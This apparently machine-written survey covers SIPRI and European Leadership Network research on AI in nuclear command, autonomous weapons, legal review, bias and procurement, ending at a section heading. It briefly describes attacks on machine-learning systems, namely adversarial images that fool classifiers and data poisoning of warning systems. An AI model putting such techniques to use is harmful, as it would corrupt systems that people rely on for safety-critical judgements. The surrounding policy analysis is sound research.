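# SIPRI and European Leadership Network studies of AI and nuclear risk

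## Nuclear command, strategic stability and the two institutes

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the London-based European Leadership Network (ELN) have for several years studied whether artificial intelligence makes nuclear war more or less likely. Most of this work deals with routine uses of AI, such as software that sorts satellite data or drafts options for a commander, and with how rival states react when they suspect each other of having such software. Machines that might fire nuclear weapons by themselves are a small part of the subject.

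Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, count 12,187 warheads worldwide at the start of 2026. Armed forces held about 9,745 of them ready for possible use, and had deployed 4,012 of these with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high operational alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. These are the warheads a government could most readily fire in response to a warning. All the figures are estimates from public information, and they have become harder to check because New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The world total is still falling as Russia and the United States dismantle old warheads, but SIPRI's *Increasing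 focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that it will probably start to rise in the coming years.

### From a sensor to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The American system is a patchwork that grew over seven decades. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites an estimate of 204 systems. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts over 250 components. It also explains the requirement that shapes the whole system, which specialists call "always/never": the forces must always be able to carry out a President's order to launch, whatever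 the damage, and must never launch without one. These aims conflict, since most things that let a weapon be launched faster also make it easier to launch by mistake.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine within minutes of launch. Ground-based radars pick up the missile later, in mid-flight, and track its path. Computers compare the sensor data with known signs of a launch and automatically generate an alert when the data cross a preset threshold. In the United States, two independent kinds of sensor must agree first, so a radar or an aircraft must confirm a satellite report, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. The alert goes to command centres, mainly one inside the Pentagon, where officers check it against other available sources.

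If the warning survives that check, the next step is a conference. Its purpose, according to Harvey (2024) in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, is to give the President and senior advisers what they need to assess the attack and decide on a response in time. Only the President can order nuclear use. The order goes out as an emergency action message, which crews in silos, submarines and bombers must be able to authenticate. The system must then keep control of whatever forces survive. Every step has to fit within the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which can travel from Russia to the United States in less than thirty minutes.

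Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure for responding to a warning of attack from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In peacetime, the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. When an alarm reached the General Staff, the duty officer set up a conference call among the political and military leaders, who could agree to issue a "preliminary command". This command only opened the channels through which a launch order could later be sent. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond.

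A Soviet backup system called Perimeter could send the launch order by rocket straight to the silos if the usual links failed. In the 1980s, officials discussed an automatic mode that would retaliate with no human involved, but Podvig finds that the leadership gave it too little support and that the system never ran that way. Popular accounts nonetheless call Perimeter the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic.

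China's nuclear command system is simpler and newer than the two cold war systems, while India and Pakistan place authority in collective bodies under their prime ministers. Su, Wan and colleagues note in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications in China, while Americans use it for the whole infrastructure.

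The American nuclear command chain already uses software at most stages. Saltini and colleagues list programs that combine raw sensor feeds and characterise a threat, programs that track which forces are ready, programs that lay out options and their consequences for leaders short of time, and programs that compose the authenticated order once a person has decided. None of these programs decides whether to launch. By "human control" over nuclear weapons, governments mean at least that people keep making that decision, but they have not agreed on what else it requires.

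### Written rules and learned patterns

Much of this software is of an old type. Vladislav Chernavskikh's background paper for SIPRI (2024) distinguishes two main ways of building AI systems. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as to report a launch if a heat source reaches a certain brightness and moves in a certain way. Both superpowers put such systems into nuclear command during the cold war. Their behaviour is predictable, and an engineer can trace an output to the rule that produced it. But the rules cover only what their writers thought of, and people have to keep revising them as circumstances change.

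Machine learning derives a model from data instead of from rules written by developers. Developers repeatedly run an algorithm over a large set of examples, and it adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until they capture statistical patterns in the data. The finished model applies those parameters to new inputs. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, is behind most of the past decade's progress and is good at recognising images, speech and signals, but it is hard to establish why a model gave a particular answer. Su and colleagues also report a common worry that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on.

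Large language models are also machine-learning systems. They became practical after 2017, when Google introduced the transformer, a network design whose output improves predictably as developers add data and computing power. Developers train a model on a vast amount of text and can then fine-tune it for a narrower job with far less. The best-known examples are the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Because these models can summarise intelligence reports and draft arguments for a course of action, they are better suited to supporting deliberation in the command chain than to processing radar data.

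It is uncertain how much of the newer technology has entered nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda think it clear that machine learning now contributes to many NC3 systems, but assume that it is mainly used for support work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and monitoring forces daily. Saltini and colleagues expect it to spread into warning and decision support, and consider it highly likely that this has begun. They cite good evidence from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that AI was central to modernising the way NC3 handles data, and that human judgement would remain the final authority. They also cite the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear laboratories, but this is weaker evidence, because a laboratory can try out a model on research problems without any command post depending on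 it.

### Stability and escalation

Both institutes judge these changes by their effect on strategic stability. Su and colleagues define it as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, includes only crisis stability in its definition. The difference matters because a technology might set off a costly missile race without tempting anyone to strike first.

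Crisis stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little by firing early. The surviving force can be small. A Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an American strike, and estimated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Counterforce, the targeting of an adversary's military forces and above all its nuclear weapons and their command systems, weakens a state's confidence that it could retaliate. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough for a disarming strike of this kind, which is one reason the Soviet leadership could plan to wait.

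A state's launch posture reflects how long it thinks it can wait before retaliating. It may plan to ride out an attack and retaliate afterwards, or to launch under attack, when the first warheads have exploded and others are still on their way. It may also adopt launch on warning, which allows a launch when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Podvig attributes launch on warning to the United States. The Soviet Union considered it but preferred to ride out an attack, and in the 1980s began moving towards launch under attack. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has named reliable data on incoming ballistic missiles as a ground for nuclear use, which sounds like launch on warning. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the reasons for the old Soviet procedure still apply.

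How much a state relies on software when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons depends on its posture. A state that launches on warning bases the decision entirely on its sensors and the programs that interpret them. If it instead plans to ride out an attack before responding, it will eventually recognize a false alarm because nothing has exploded. AI can therefore do harm even when it is outside the command system. If it helped one state find another's mobile missiles or submarines, the second state might adopt a faster posture to avoid losing its forces, and would then depend more on its own warning computers.

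Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for instance when it strikes first because it believes an attack is imminent. It is inadvertent when a state does not expect its action to escalate the conflict, usually because it does not realise that the action crosses a rival's threshold. A conventional strike on a satellite that also serves the rival's nuclear forces could have this effect, and such sharing between conventional and nuclear forces, known as entanglement, is common. Escalation is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised action. A launch in response to a false alarm could be classed as deliberate or accidental, because the leaders would intend to launch but be wrong about the reason.

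### The false alarm of September 1983

The stock example of a person overruling a machine's warning is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov of the Soviet Union. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was in command of a bunker south of Moscow, where officers checked reports from Oko, a satellite warning system that had joined the Soviet command system only that year. East-West relations were bad, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion. Oko reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more.

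Petrov judged the alarm to be false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that an American attack would have come as a barrage meant to cripple the country, and five missiles could not do that. He also doubted the satellites. The more reliable ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the likely cause of the false alarm from the positions of the satellite and the sun. Cosmos 1382 viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Close to the equinox, though, the satellite, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, and the computer counted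 each cloud that lit up as another launch. The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle.

Su and colleagues cite the incident to show the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems, and it readily supports that reading. The designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals, and the computers got it wrong.

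The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is harder to sustain. Podvig, a co-author of the 2000 account, disputed this claim in a 2022 essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. At least three further layers of assessment, ending with the General Staff, stood above Petrov's bunker, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. If they had all missed it, the most drastic step open to the leadership was the preliminary command, and no missiles would have been launched until warheads exploded on Soviet soil. This argument assumes that procedure would have been followed, which is not always the case in a crisis. Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept quiet.

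Petrov drew on knowledge the computer lacked, such as how a nuclear war would plausibly begin and how far to trust new equipment, and this is the best argument the case offers for keeping people in the decision chain. But he would have drawn the same main inference if five real missiles had been in the air. Another officer might have believed the screen, as people often do with machines (automation bias), and one incident cannot show how often that would happen. It also reveals little about machine learning, because early-warning software of the period followed written rules. The incident supports adding a second type of sensor, and adopting a posture that lets leaders wait, at least as strongly as it supports relying on human judgement.

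### How the institutes work

SIPRI was founded in 1966 and describes itself as an independent international institute. Its researchers work from open sources. To study AI, they read official statements, policy documents and academic writing, some of it in Chinese, and test their ideas in workshops with experts and officials. They usually publish reports with recommendations for governments.

The ELN relies more on people who have held office. It began its project on new technologies and nuclear decisions in 2020. In a typical exercise, described on its *Nuclear and New Technologies* page, twenty former senior practitioners, from posts such as NATO secretary general and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, worked through a worst-case scenario built from data on technological trends. The network later held a similar conversation with younger specialists. Its researchers also conduct interviews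 and publish policy papers. In one paper, the European Leadership Network (2025) accepts that cautious use of AI could help with intelligence collection and situational awareness, but warns of grave risks from its unreliability, opacity and exposure to cyberattack.

The two institutes are less independent of each other than they may appear. Both have received funding from the German Federal Foreign Office and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and they draw on much the same small circle of authors. Alice Saltini wrote the ELN's 2023 study of AI in nuclear command, which SIPRI's researchers cite, and was first author of the Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 primer.

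Neither institute has access to classified command systems, so their evidence is uneven. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a February 2026 survey, found that China and India have released little official information on their NC3, while the United States has historically published a great deal. Outsiders therefore have detailed knowledge mostly of the American system, and researchers studying other countries often have to draw inferences from government statements about military AI in general. Former officials can fill some of the gaps, but their knowledge dates from when they left, and secrecy limits what they can share.

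## SIPRI on autonomous weapons: the 2017 survey, legal review, bias and responsibility

Manufacturers advertise conventional weapons, so outsiders can learn far more about the software in them than about the software in nuclear command systems. SIPRI published a book on arms and AI in 1987, but its present research on autonomous weapons took shape around talks that governments began in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. By 2017, a coalition of campaign groups and 19 states wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, while most other states said they were still trying to understand the technology. To help those states, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) spent a year surveying what military machines could already do without a person, and published the results in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy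 in Weapon Systems*.

### A count of 381 systems

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. They apply the term to individual functions rather than whole weapons. A drone that flies itself to an area but waits for a person to approve an attack is autonomous in navigation but not in the use of force. Diplomats had become stuck on how independent a weapon must be to count as "fully" autonomous. The researchers advised them to ask instead which tasks machines perform and how this changes human control, a term whose meaning states still dispute. Their approach suits nuclear forces well because software performs separate steps between the sensor and the launch order, each with its own risks.

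By April 2017, SIPRI's survey covered 381 systems that twelve large arms-producing countries had deployed or were developing. The researchers took the details from trade guides, company websites, press articles, scientific papers, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system and graded the reliability of what they found. The survey covered 175 armed systems, 195 unarmed ones and 11 that the researchers could not classify. They included unarmed robots partly because an army could arm them later.

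| Function | Systems | Typical automated tasks in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Following a set route, homing on a signal, taking off and landing |
| Targeting | 154 | Finding, tracking and ranking targets, and in some cases firing |
| Intelligence | 56 | Detecting explosives, intruders, gunfire or objects at sea |
| Interoperability | 55 | Sharing sensor data, moving in formation during trials |
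| Health management | 42 | Recharging, refuelling, detecting faults |

Many systems appear in more than one row. The collection is incomplete, and its proportions do not reflect the world's arsenals. For instance, Boulanin and Verbruggen suspect that they undercounted health management because sales brochures rarely mention it. Nobody could survey nuclear command systems this way, because they have no sales brochures or export customers.

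Much of the autonomy in the table was modest. Most self-navigating systems followed a list of coordinates that an operator had entered. Ground vehicles, which have to cope with obstacles and changing terrain, usually needed a detailed map in advance. Swarms existed only in trials. In one of the largest trials, held in 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew together on a surveillance exercise.

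### Weapons that chose their own targets

Automated targeting still relied on a method from the 1970s, in which target recognition software compares sensor data with a library of stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank, the speed of a missile or the sound of a submarine. The software works reliably when the weather is good and the target stands out from its background, and makes many more false detections when either condition fails. It could not detect whether civilians were standing beside a tank or, with one known exception, whether a person was surrendering. The exception was a South Korean sentry gun that recognised raised arms.

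In 50 of the 154 systems with automated targeting, the software only advised an operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 24, nearly all unarmed, passed target data to other forces. For 31 more, mostly air defences, Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether a person had to approve each attack. The remaining 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement.

Most of those 49 were defensive. Automatic air defences date back to the Second World War, and at least 89 countries had them. The American Phalanx gun, which protects ships, checks whether an object is approaching, is on course to hit the ship and is moving at a speed within set limits. A commander switches the gun on and can stop it at any time. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, act too fast for anyone to supervise a shot. One that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop only anti-tank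 missiles fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within ten metres.

The survey found only three models of sentry gun, two South Korean and one Israeli. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password before the gun can fire. According to DODAAM, all its customers used that mode.

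Loitering weapons, small expendable aircraft that circle over an area and dive into a target, were an exception to the defensive pattern. Four operational models, all Israeli, could find and attack targets on their own once launched, though they seemed to do so only against air defence radars, which are detectable by their emissions. The United States, Germany and Britain had started similar projects but cancelled them, partly because of controversy over letting a machine choose targets.

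Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets by themselves, but their report includes a counterexample, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. The missile, already in service, could search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and attack those it found without further approval after launch. The researchers left guided missiles out of their count because covering them would have taken a separate study. Their finding that self-targeting weapons were mostly defensive depends partly on this exclusion.

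### Changes since 2017

The 2017 survey is now dated. At the time, machine learning in weapons was still experimental, and the researchers saw no declared arms race over autonomy. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) treats machine learning as the normal basis of military AI and describes an apparent arms race. In 2020, Azerbaijan used large numbers of AI-enabled loitering weapons against Armenian air defences. Ukraine uses drones that carry out part of an attack on their own, because Russian jamming can cut the link to the operator. Its military units can buy such equipment from Brave1, a government-run online marketplace with more than 1,000 products.

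Israel relied extensively on AI to plan and conduct operations in Gaza. Goussac and Boulanin cite a Guardian report that it used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets there. A survey of weapons and robots would largely miss such software, because it lists targets for people rather than firing at them. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised diplomats to look beyond targeting to the processing of intelligence, and that advice is now more useful than their count.

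The suppliers have changed too. In 2017, commercial technology companies led the research but often had little interest in military contracts. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* describes some of the largest technology companies as key suppliers to the military. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) records a greater presence of producers from China, Russia, Turkey and eastern Europe. Both publications come from campaign groups, but Goussac and Boulanin also find that military AI increasingly originates in the commercial sector. They caution that precise information is so scarce that it is difficult to judge how much difference AI has made in the wars themselves.

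### Legal review under Article 36

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result.

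The words "some or all" matter for autonomous weapons because few of them are unlawful everywhere. Lawyers disagree about sentry guns, for example. Some hold that a gun that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian would always be unlawful in fully autonomous mode. Others think it could be lawful where no civilians can reasonably be expected, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. A review therefore has to cover both the weapon and how the army intends to use it.

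Goussac and Boulanin identify several gaps in the review duty, which applies only to the protocol's members. The treaty does not define "new", which causes trouble when a supplier updates its software every few weeks and each update may change how the weapon behaves. It also does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a state could decide that a program which only recommends targets needs no review.

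The gaps are wider still for nuclear forces. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and Britain and France joined it on the understanding that its new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. Warning software that detects rocket engines by their heat is also hard to describe as a weapon. Governments could still voluntarily require a formal review, with lawyers and engineers present, before any new software enters the command chain. The legal question would be different, because reviewers of conventional weapons mainly ask whether a weapon can strike lawfully, while the main danger of warning software is that it misleads the people who decide whether to strike at all.

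### Why learning systems are hard to test

A legal reviewer needs to know what a weapon will do and depends on engineers to find out. According to Goussac and Boulanin, engineers testing an aircraft or a missile can rely on the same conditions producing the same result, and they have spent decades refining their tests. A trained model whose parameters no longer change will usually also produce the same result under the same conditions, but its behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to its behaviour in a slightly different one.

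Boulanin and Verbruggen illustrate this with two experiments on image recognition. In the first, researchers altered a picture of a lion so slightly that no person would notice, and the software labelled it a library. In the second, researchers generated images that were meaningless to people, and the software identified them as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Testing the software on ordinary photographs would not have revealed either failure.

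Mathematical proof would be the best remedy. Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program will never enter a dangerous state, but such proofs are difficult to produce for machine learning. They therefore rely on simulations and field trials, which cover only a sample of the situations the system may face. When the system fails, engineers often can't trace the cause because the model is opaque. Training data are also hard to obtain. A target recognition model needs examples of each target against different backgrounds and in different weather, but armed forces have few examples and often classify them.

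A system that keeps learning after deployment is even harder to assess, because the version in the field is no longer the one that engineers tested and lawyers approved. Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted diplomats to distinguish this "online" learning from "offline" learning, which takes place before deployment. The distinction has become less clear now that suppliers retrain and update models throughout their service life. Enemies will also look for inputs that fool the system, and a trial without an intelligent opponent cannot show how it would cope.

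Goussac and Boulanin want legal review to start as early as possible in the design, while changes are still affordable, and to be repeated as the system evolves. They also want states to keep their own capacity for testing, or to oversee trusted outside evaluators, so that states don't have to rely on a supplier's claims. SIPRI's 2017 survey recommended learning from the aerospace, car and robotics industries, which also have to show that autonomous machines are safe.

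These methods would also apply to some nuclear software. Warning satellites observe space launches and missile tests, so engineers can check whether a new program recognises a rocket. They cannot check how it would perform during a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Simulated attacks can partly substitute for real data, but their designers have to guess what an attack would look like, and a model trained on the simulations may do well in the test only because it has learned those guesses.

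### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

If tests cannot establish how a weapon will behave everywhere, an army can restrict where and how it uses the weapon. SIPRI developed this idea with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war. Their 2020 report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, groups the possible restrictions into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on its environment, and human supervision.

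Several weapons in the 2017 survey already had limits of these kinds. People decide in advance what sort of target a loitering weapon may attack, where it may fly and for how long. The Harpy targets only radars. Flight time matters because a newer model, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours, long enough for civilians to move into an area that was empty at launch. The land-based version of the Phalanx gun, called Centurion, fires only at incoming projectiles, while the ship-based gun can also engage fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

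Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, for example with fences, warnings or exclusion zones. Air defence crews do something similar with information, by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system and marking out zones where it is safe to fire.

Supervision is the most familiar limit and the one that depends most on time. The operator of a Harop, another Israeli loitering weapon, can call off an attack in supervised mode until a few seconds before impact. The crew of a tank with an active protection system can switch the system off but cannot assess a particular shot. The less a person can do once a weapon is active, the more its safety depends on a narrow range of targets and a controlled environment. A tank's protection system is tolerable because it fires only at objects flying towards the tank. Even so, its explosive rounds can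 injure soldiers or civilians nearby, which was one reason the United States had not fielded such a system by 2017.

A military could apply only part of this scheme to nuclear forces. Fences and exclusion zones cannot contain the effects of a nuclear warhead, and an early-warning network has to watch enormous areas in whatever conditions an attacker chooses. A government can still limit a program's task, for example by allowing it to report a launch but not to recommend a response, or by cutting any electronic path between the program and the weapons. Officers could also supervise the program, but they would have minutes to assess a warning, and a person who sees only the computer's conclusion has little to check it against.

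### Who is responsible for unlawful harm

On 3 July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and already convinced that they faced an attack, believed it was a descending fighter. Stanislav Petrov's case was the opposite, because the computer he doubted was wrong. Boulanin and Verbruggen use the *Vincennes* case to show that human supervision does not reliably prevent mistakes if the crew lacks training or the display is too complex to read in an emergency.

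Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when people override a machine that was right, but harder when the machine selects the wrong target and nobody intended the result. Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Boulanin examined this problem in a 2022 SIPRI report on accountability for violations of humanitarian law. They start from the position that people and states must be accountable because a machine cannot be. Two bodies of law apply. The law of state responsibility makes a state answerable for the conduct of its armed forces. International criminal law allows a court to punish an individual, but the court usually has to establish what that person knew and intended.

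A single strike may involve a developer who chose the training data, an official who accepted the test results, an officer who set the search area and an operator who watched the screen. Each may have acted reasonably on what the others had told them. A criminal court might therefore convict nobody, even though the victims' government could still have a claim against the attacking state. Investigators would also have to establish that there was a violation, since civilians can die in a lawful attack. They would need records of what the system detected and why it fired, but if the model is opaque, there may be no record of why it fired.

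Goussac and Boulanin argue that a purchase contract should state which party is accountable for which risks and failures, and that it should be clear who makes each purchasing decision. Settling duties in advance is the practical answer, and the only part of the discussion with much value for nuclear weapons. A trial after a mistaken launch would come too late to matter, and the prospect of one is unlikely to sway a leader who believes missiles are on their way. But a named official who has to sign for the reliability of a warning program has a reason to refuse it if it tests poorly.

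### From a skewed dataset to a wrongful strike

Most national and international statements of principle on military AI call for reducing harmful bias, but none of those that Goussac and Boulanin compare specifies which kinds of bias. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun took up that question in a SIPRI background paper in December 2024. They focus on systems whose skewed performance leads them to treat groups of people differently without justification, for example by sex, ethnicity or class. The skew can come from the society that produced the data, from developers' choices in processing the data and building the model, or from how people use the system. In 2025, SIPRI held an expert workshop on bias and humanitarian law with participants from governments, the Red Cross, Palantir and OpenAI.

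Boulanin and Verbruggen mention an intelligence program that shows how such a skew could lead to a strike. The United States allegedly used machine learning to search the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for couriers carrying messages between al-Qaeda members. The steps and figures that follow are hypothetical, apart from the 55 million.

Suppose the developers have records for a few known couriers, and the model learns that couriers travel often, make short calls and visit certain districts. Journalists, aid workers and traders in the border areas do the same. The training data is skewed because it includes hardly any of them with a label that explains their behaviour, so the model cannot distinguish them from couriers.

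Next, the developers choose the score at which the model flags someone. They accept a setting that flags one innocent person in 10,000. Applied to 55 million people, it produces about 5,500 false matches. If there are 100 real couriers and the model finds half of them, the list contains 50 couriers among roughly 5,550 names, so more than 99 per cent of the people on it are innocent. Any search for something rare will suffer from this kind of error. It becomes bias because it falls unevenly, on people whose work or home makes them resemble the couriers in the sample.

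An analyst then receives the names with the highest scores. The analyst knows that the model is right about 99.99 per cent of innocent people and takes this to mean that a flagged person is almost certainly a courier. A second source might correct the mistake, but if the analyst only goes back to the same phone records, they will seem to confirm the match. A commander who orders a strike on this basis attacks a civilian, and the rule of distinction has failed even though no one in the chain meant to break it. A further SIPRI paper in 2025 dealt with this connection between bias and humanitarian law.

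Bias against social groups has little to do with detecting missiles, but the arithmetic applies with more force. Nuclear attacks are so much rarer than couriers that almost any alarm will be false, however accurate the sensor. A version of the data problem also applies, since a model trained mainly on one rival's exercises may misclassify another's, or label an unfamiliar but harmless movement of forces as preparation for war.

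### Procurement and the influence of industry

Many of these problems are locked in when a ministry writes its requirements and signs a contract, before soldiers see the system, so Goussac and Boulanin studied how governments buy military AI. They reviewed policy documents and academic work, interviewed officials, held a closed workshop, and compared Ukraine, the United States and Britain. Canada's defence department and the Dutch defence ministry paid for the project, and the Canadians joined SIPRI in presenting the results at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026.

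Traditional procurement suits large hardware with fixed specifications. American planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. AI companies have product cycles of weeks or months. Governments have responded by working more closely with suppliers, fielding a basic version early and improving it in service, and trying quicker ways to check that a product is safe and lawful. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In 2024 Britain set a three-year limit for digital programmes.

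Both governments have principles on responsible AI, and an American directive requires rigorous testing and senior approval for autonomous weapons. Goussac and Boulanin could not tell from public documents how officials reconcile these demands with the shorter timetable. Ukraine reportedly reviews products on legal and ethical grounds before it funds or lists them on Brave1, but few details are public, and its digital ministry has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence.

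Goussac and Boulanin recommend that a ministry first ask whether it needs AI for the task. It should then write its principles into the specification as acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test procedures, and publish what it expects of suppliers. It also needs a way to check suppliers' claims, which Britain has begun to build with its AI Model Arena, a shared platform for testing models against the defence ministry's benchmarks.

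This is sensible, but there is little evidence that governments can have both speed and care. None of the three cases shows a government achieving both, and the report gives no example of an acceptable error rate for any system. Goussac and Boulanin concede that the specific measures need further work.

SIPRI's procurement proposals would be the easiest of its proposals for conventional weapons to apply to nuclear command. States also buy warning and planning software under contract, and can refuse to pay until the supplier discloses its test results and the origin of its training data. Because of secrecy, states could not publish the requirements in detail and few outside evaluators would have the necessary clearance, so the ministry buying the software would have to employ more experts itself.

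Goussac and Boulanin warn that closer work with suppliers can become a way for companies to shape what the military thinks it needs. Companies already help make the case for moving quickly. OpenAI has stressed the need to stay ahead of China, and Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology firms, gave evidence on the pace of AI development to a British parliamentary inquiry.

The same concern extends to international rules. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Blanchard and Bruun describe how companies' participation in policy talks can become undue influence over norms and standards. States have reason to invite companies because they build and often maintain the systems and know what is technically feasible. Governments insist that the decisions remain theirs alone, but Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does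 not make a decision independent, and that officials need enough knowledge of their own to set the terms on which companies take part. A ministry that cannot test a supplier's product is badly placed to judge the supplier's advice on how to regulate it. At talks in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, states are due to discuss what they want from international policy on military AI.

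## SIPRI's regional volumes of 2019 and 2020: Europe and America, East Asia, South Asia

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons cover only conventional arms, and by 2018 few researchers had asked how machine learning might affect nuclear forces. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded a two-year SIPRI project on the question. Its organisers suspected the answer would differ by region, so they held workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, in Beijing that September and in Colombo in February 2019. Specialists in AI and in nuclear policy sat on panels together, then worked through crisis scenarios in small groups.

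These meetings led to three essay collections, all titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, which has 14 contributors. Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume, which has 13 authors from China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Topychkanov (2020) edited the South Asian volume, which has eight authors. The project closed with a joint report, SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020).

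Most chapters are short and give their authors' judgement, with little new data. They are most useful as a record of what informed people in each region feared. Many contributors had met at the workshops, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

All three volumes use Pavel Podvig's definition of strategic stability as a condition in which states are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy makes it his main point in the first volume that, under this definition, a mistaken belief can damage stability as much as a weapon can. A government may change its posture if it wrongly believes that a rival's AI can defeat its retaliatory force. Outsiders cannot count AI as they count missiles, because it is software.

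### Where machine learning would fit

In a chapter of his own, Boulanin examines what machine learning and autonomy could add to each part of a state's nuclear forces. He expects them to add most to early warning and surveillance. A drone could recognise an unusual troop movement by itself, and software could search different kinds of intelligence for signs of a coming attack. He expects little change in command systems, which already rely heavily on automation. Older rule-based software would be enough to automate them further, but nuclear-armed states seem to agree that they should not do so.

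Boulanin doubts some analysts' prediction that large numbers of underwater drones will soon make missile submarines easy to find. Few of the sensors these drones carry can detect a deeply submerged submarine, their range is short, and the submarines patrol vast areas. Drones that wait at a strait or near an enemy's exit routes are a more realistic threat. This argument has held up because the main obstacles are limits in sensors and power supplies, which better software does not remove.

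Machine learning also gives attackers new methods of attack. Boulanin mentions forged audio or video orders to nuclear weapons crews, and data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a warning system learns from. He concludes that the technology will change how nuclear forces work but will not overturn nuclear strategy.

Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, writes about the United States, which was starting a 30-year modernisation programme costing over $1 trillion, including more than $40 billion for command and early warning. Better algorithms could reduce false alarms by helping radar distinguish missiles from birds and aircraft. But Stoutland asks whether officials would be comfortable acting on a warning if nobody could explain simply how the software reached it.

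### Older false alarms, and who automates

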